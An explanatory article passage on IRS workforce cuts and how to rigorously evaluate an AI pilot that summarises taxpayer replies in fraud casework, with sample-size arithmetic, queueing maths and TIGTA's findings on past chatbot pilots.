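The number of IRS employees fell from about 103,000 in January 2025 to 74,000 a year later, according to TIGTA's *Major Management Challenges Facing the IRS*. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) reports that the agency hired about 2,000 people in that time and lost 31,273, of whom 11,330 left Taxpayer Services, the division that includes Clifford's unit. The IRS also lost 32% of its tax examiners, who review and process returns. In October 2025, Bloomberg Tax's *Downsized IRS Faces Tough 2026 Filing Season, Watchdog Warns* listed return integrity among the functions that had lost between 17% and 19% of their staff, so Clifford's unit seems to have lost a smaller share than the IRS as a whole.

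Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, believes technology can make up for the missing employees, and Heckman reported in October that Bisignano was pushing for an "AI-first IRS". *Less people and better results* (Heckman, 2026) covers his April testimony to senators, in which he called the 2026 filing season the most successful in the agency's history. More than 90% of people who filed electronically received their refund within 21 days, and enforcement revenue was up 12% on the previous year.

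In March, Bisignano told a House committee that the IRS now had the right number of employees. According to Government Executive's *After shedding 25,000 employees*, he acknowledged that no study supported that number, but said he had never found one supporting the earlier figure of more than 100,000 either. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes the old number was correct, but it doesn't show that the new one is enough.

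The IRS is already counting on the expected gains in its plans. It wants to cut nearly 4,000 more jobs and acknowledged in a budget document that it could not maintain its performance with fewer people unless it modernized, according to Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026). Officials may therefore find it awkward to report that a tool like Clifford's does not work.

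TIGTA partly agrees with Bisignano. It considers the current headcount consistent with past staffing and thinks the IRS will need more automation and AI to offset the cuts. But it is concerned that the cuts came quickly and took many experienced employees. It also believes the IRS still has to hire people for some core work. By late February 2026, the office that processes tax returns had failed to fill 58% of its 1,900 approved positions.

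GAO warned that the IRS's workforce changes could worsen its long-standing delays in processing returns. Another GAO review, *IRS Financial Reporting*, found that these changes had contributed to new weaknesses in internal controls. GAO also found that the IRS sometimes did not know whether an AI project was active, paused or canceled, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Members of Congress disagree largely along party lines. At the March hearing, Republicans praised Bisignano's changes and said fewer constituents were asking their offices for help with taxes. Richard Neal, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of covering up "self-inflicted failures" by giving service jobs to people with no experience in them. Another Democrat, Jimmy Panetta, said constituents were seeing long lines and work that was either rushed or very slow. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren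 and other senators opened an investigation into whether Bisignano had misled Congress about staffing (Atkinson, 2026, *Warren, Dems investigate whether IRS CEO misled Congress*). In an internal memo obtained by NOTUS, the IRS warned that staff shortages endangered the 2026 filing season.

Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, told Thomson Reuters that the agency has to test new technology but has lost many of the people who "know where the potholes are". Testing the tool requires such people, because someone who has read thousands of replies is more likely to notice when a summary leaves out an important page.

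### Six measures of success

Bisignano told senators that callers who get through to an IRS employee wait nine minutes on average. Heckman reported that when Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, had people call the line for individual taxpayers, they waited 28 minutes on average. The IRS figure leaves out callers who hang up before an employee answers. The two figures may also cover different phone lines and dates, so both could be correct.

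The IRS could make a similar omission in the pilot by timing only the cases that the tool finishes. Suppose the tool prepares 700 of 1,000 replies and passes the 300 messiest cases back to employees. The average time for the 700 could look excellent even if the other 300 took longer than before.

The tool could also improve one result while making another worse, so the IRS needs to measure several things separately.

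| Measure | What the IRS would count | What could make the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | All employees' time, including checking and correcting the tool's work | Leaving out cases that the tool passes back |
| Total waiting time | Days from the hold to the refund or final refusal | Starting the clock when the tool receives the reply |
| Omissions | Case files that lack a fact or document that could change the decision | Using checkers who read only the summary |
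| Wrong decisions | Honest taxpayers refused and false claims paid, as two figures | Adding the two together |
| Reversals on review | Decisions that a second reviewer or a court changes | Counting only the people who appeal |
| Differences between groups | All of the above for each kind of taxpayer and reply | Reporting only the average |

A single accuracy figure can hide a change in who is harmed by the mistakes. Suppose employees without the tool decide 1,000 cases, wrongly denying refunds to 20 honest taxpayers and paying 40 false claims. With the tool, they deny refunds to 40 honest taxpayers and pay 10 false claims. Accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, but twice as many honest taxpayers lose their refunds. The IRS might defend this trade-off because it stops 30 more false claims, but it can make that case only if it publishes both error counts.

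Reversals on appeal are easy to count but can be misleading. A low rate may mean that the decisions were good, or that people gave up or didn't know how to appeal. Michigan learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong by re-examining cases that had not gone through an appeal. The IRS could do the same during the pilot by asking experienced examiners to decide a random sample of cases again from the original pages, without seeing the summary or the first decision.

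A much simpler IRS tool has already provided unequal service. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), people using the English version of an IRS chatbot could type a question, while those using the Spanish version could only choose from preset options. In the pilot, the IRS could compare replies in English and Spanish, typed and handwritten letters, and taxpayers with and without a professional to help them.

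### Why refunds may not come much faster

Victims of identity theft wait longest, about 20 months. TIGTA found that most of this time passes before an employee is free to work on the case. This supports Clifford's argument, because a tool that saves employees time would let them reach the next case sooner. The IRS has also lost nearly 300 employees trained for these cases. Over two years, the delays contributed to more than $124 million in interest on late refunds.

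But the wait would shrink much less than the reading time. When employees take cases in the order they arrive, a new case's wait in months is roughly the number of open cases divided by the number closed each month. If the IRS has 400,000 open cases and closes 20,000 a month, the wait is 20 months.

Suppose each case takes an employee five hours, including two spent reading and assembling papers. If the tool halves those two hours, each case takes four hours, and the same employees can close 25,000 cases a month. The taxpayer's wait then falls by only a fifth, to 16 months.

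The wait would keep falling if the IRS closed more cases than it received. If it received 20,000 cases a month and closed 25,000, the backlog would shrink by 60,000 in a year, to 340,000, and the wait would drop to between 13 and 14 months.

The IRS could also cancel the gain by reducing the staff who work on these cases. If it moved a fifth of them to other work, the rest would close 20,000 cases a month, and a backlog of 400,000 would again mean a wait of 20 months. Time per case would still be 20% lower, but no victim would get an answer sooner.

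The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Reduce Average Time to Resolve Identity Theft Victim Assistance Cases* (2026) sets a target of four months. To reach it in this example, the IRS would have to close 100,000 cases a month, or keep its present speed and cut the backlog to 80,000, and faster reading alone is very unlikely to achieve either.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service also wants the IRS to identify cases in which it may owe the victim a refund and work on them sooner. The tool might be more useful for this, because it could read every case on the day it arrives, long before an employee opens it. Reordering the queue would not shorten the average wait, but families who need their refunds for rent could get them first.

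### How many cases a test needs

The IRS can estimate how often the tool makes serious omissions by having people compare randomly chosen case files with the taxpayers' own pages. If 1% of all files had a serious omission, the chance of finding none in 300 files would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if checkers find no serious omissions in 300 files, the IRS can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

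If the checkers find no serious omissions, dividing three by the number of files gives an approximate upper limit on the omission rate. For instance, finding none in 3,000 files would show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If the checkers find one, they need about 475 files instead of 300 to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

The basic test would take one employee about a month, since 300 files at half an hour each come to 150 hours. Even a short-staffed agency can spare that much time. Whether 1% is good enough is a separate question.

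The result would apply only to the kind of case and the version of the tool that the IRS tested. A sample of typed letters would be weak evidence of how the tool handles handwritten ones, and the IRS would need to run a new test if a vendor changed the model. The checkers may also miss some serious omissions. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 300 files would show that the rate is below 1.25%, not 1%.

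Comparing two groups takes many more files. If the tool made serious omissions in 2% of typed replies and 4% of handwritten ones, the IRS would need to check more than 1,100 replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

A simple before-and-after comparison would not be reliable because too much else is changing at the IRS. FedScoop reported that the agency's unprocessed inventory rose from 1.9 million at the start of the 2026 season to 2.4 million at the end of February. This followed the staff cuts, but managers attributed the growth in paper returns to unfinished computer programming. The IRS also sent 1,173 employees from other units to Taxpayer Services that February, according to TIGTA. If the pilot had started in the same weeks, nobody could have separated its effects from those of the other changes.

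The IRS is also changing how it measures service. Bisignano (2026), in *Written Testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano*, promised "measurable results" and announced that the IRS was replacing its measure of phone service with one that also covers web chats and automated help. The IRS also lowered its target for answering calls from 85% to 70%. This was defensible because the National Taxpayer Advocate had found that employees sometimes spent up to a third of their hours waiting for the phone to ring. But a manager could easily credit AI with an improvement that came from the lower target or from moving employees off the phones.

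Random assignment avoids most of these problems. As replies came in, the IRS could randomly send half to employees who use the tool and half to employees who don't. Both groups would work under the same rules in the same weeks, so a large difference between them would probably be due to the tool. The Los Angeles experiment with law students used this method.

Waiting time is harder to measure this way. If both groups draw on the same queue, faster work by one group also shortens the wait for the other group's taxpayers, so the test will understate the benefit. The IRS could instead introduce the tool at some of the five sites that audit by mail and compare them with the rest, but with so few sites, a local problem such as a bad manager or a snowstorm could distort the result.

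The IRS could start with closed cases, which are enough to measure what the tool omits. It would need a live trial to learn whether employees open the original pages when they are busy, and whether taxpayers get their money sooner.

### What similar tools have achieved

Agencies have published few measured results for AI that reads letters from the public. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used AI to pick out urgent letters from benefit claimants. This work is closer to prioritizing cases than to building them, and the most important measure for such a tool is how many urgent letters it misses.

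The Home Office's asylum trial is still the best government evidence on summaries, and it covered about half the measures in the table. But the time saved on each transcript does not show how much sooner an applicant got an answer. If the IRS copied the design, it would also have to count the time specialists spend checking the summaries.

Some evidence comes from another AI project at the IRS, Taxpayer 360, which the agency is developing to help employees resolve taxpayers' problems more efficiently. FedScoop reported that the project was facing delays and that people in its pilot had found bugs and other issues that the IRS had to fix before a larger release. The IRS wanted at least 5,000 employees to have the tool by September 2026, but TIGTA still described it as under development in its list of challenges for the 2027 fiscal year. A pilot is meant to find such faults, and a delay is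 better than a wide release with the bugs unfixed.

The IRS has also begun using AI to choose which large partnerships to audit. According to TIGTA, 92% of the audits closed in that program led to no change in the return. TIGTA called the results preliminary and suggested that the IRS may need to refine its models. The results don't show how well AI reads letters, because the program uses scoring models to choose returns. But outsiders can judge the program by the share of audits that led to no change, and the IRS has published no similar measure for Clifford's pilot.

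### The chat pilot that nobody evaluated

In November 2017, the IRS began a pilot that let taxpayers exchange text messages with employees who deal with unpaid taxes and missing returns. It added an automated chatbot in December 2021 and made the live chat permanent in June 2025. TIGTA found that the IRS had never assessed whether either service was effective or accurate.

The statistics the IRS collected were unreliable. One report showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although managers told TIGTA that the system allowed no more than three. IRS technology staff suspected that employees were not closing finished chats, which would have made chats seem longer and more of them seem simultaneous. In December 2025, the IRS and its vendor were still looking for the cause.

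The records of how chats ended had problems too. Employees are supposed to enter one code per chat, but for 2023 and 2024 the reports contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew about the mismatch but had not investigated it. TIGTA calculated that 54% of chats went unresolved, but warned that the bad data made the exact figure uncertain. In some of the chats counted as "resolved", the employee had only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

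The IRS nevertheless claimed in a 2023 plan that new chat features had saved time for taxpayers and employees. In an internal document, officials also linked a fall in demand for phone help to the chatbots. TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not support these claims without analyzing how the services had performed.

The IRS also ignored much of the feedback it asked for. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked people whether its information had been helpful and said the IRS was collecting their answers to improve the service. Officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS does have some survey results, in which 80% of taxpayers found its chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk.

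These chatbots did not use generative AI, so their faults are weak evidence of how well a language model would read a lease. But the measurement problems could easily recur in fraud casework. An employee who leaves one case open while working on another will distort the recorded time per case, and the IRS could count a case as closed when the employee has only passed it to another unit. Before the pilot starts, a supervisor could time 50 cases by hand and compare the results with the times the computer recorded.

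The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations on the chat services, including one to check that the data are accurate and complete. In its latest list of challenges, TIGTA also credited the agency with hiring more people to oversee AI and improving how it approves new uses. TIGTA next plans to assess how the agency governs AI. That audit could be the first independent look at Clifford's pilot, though TIGTA has not named the pilot as a subject.
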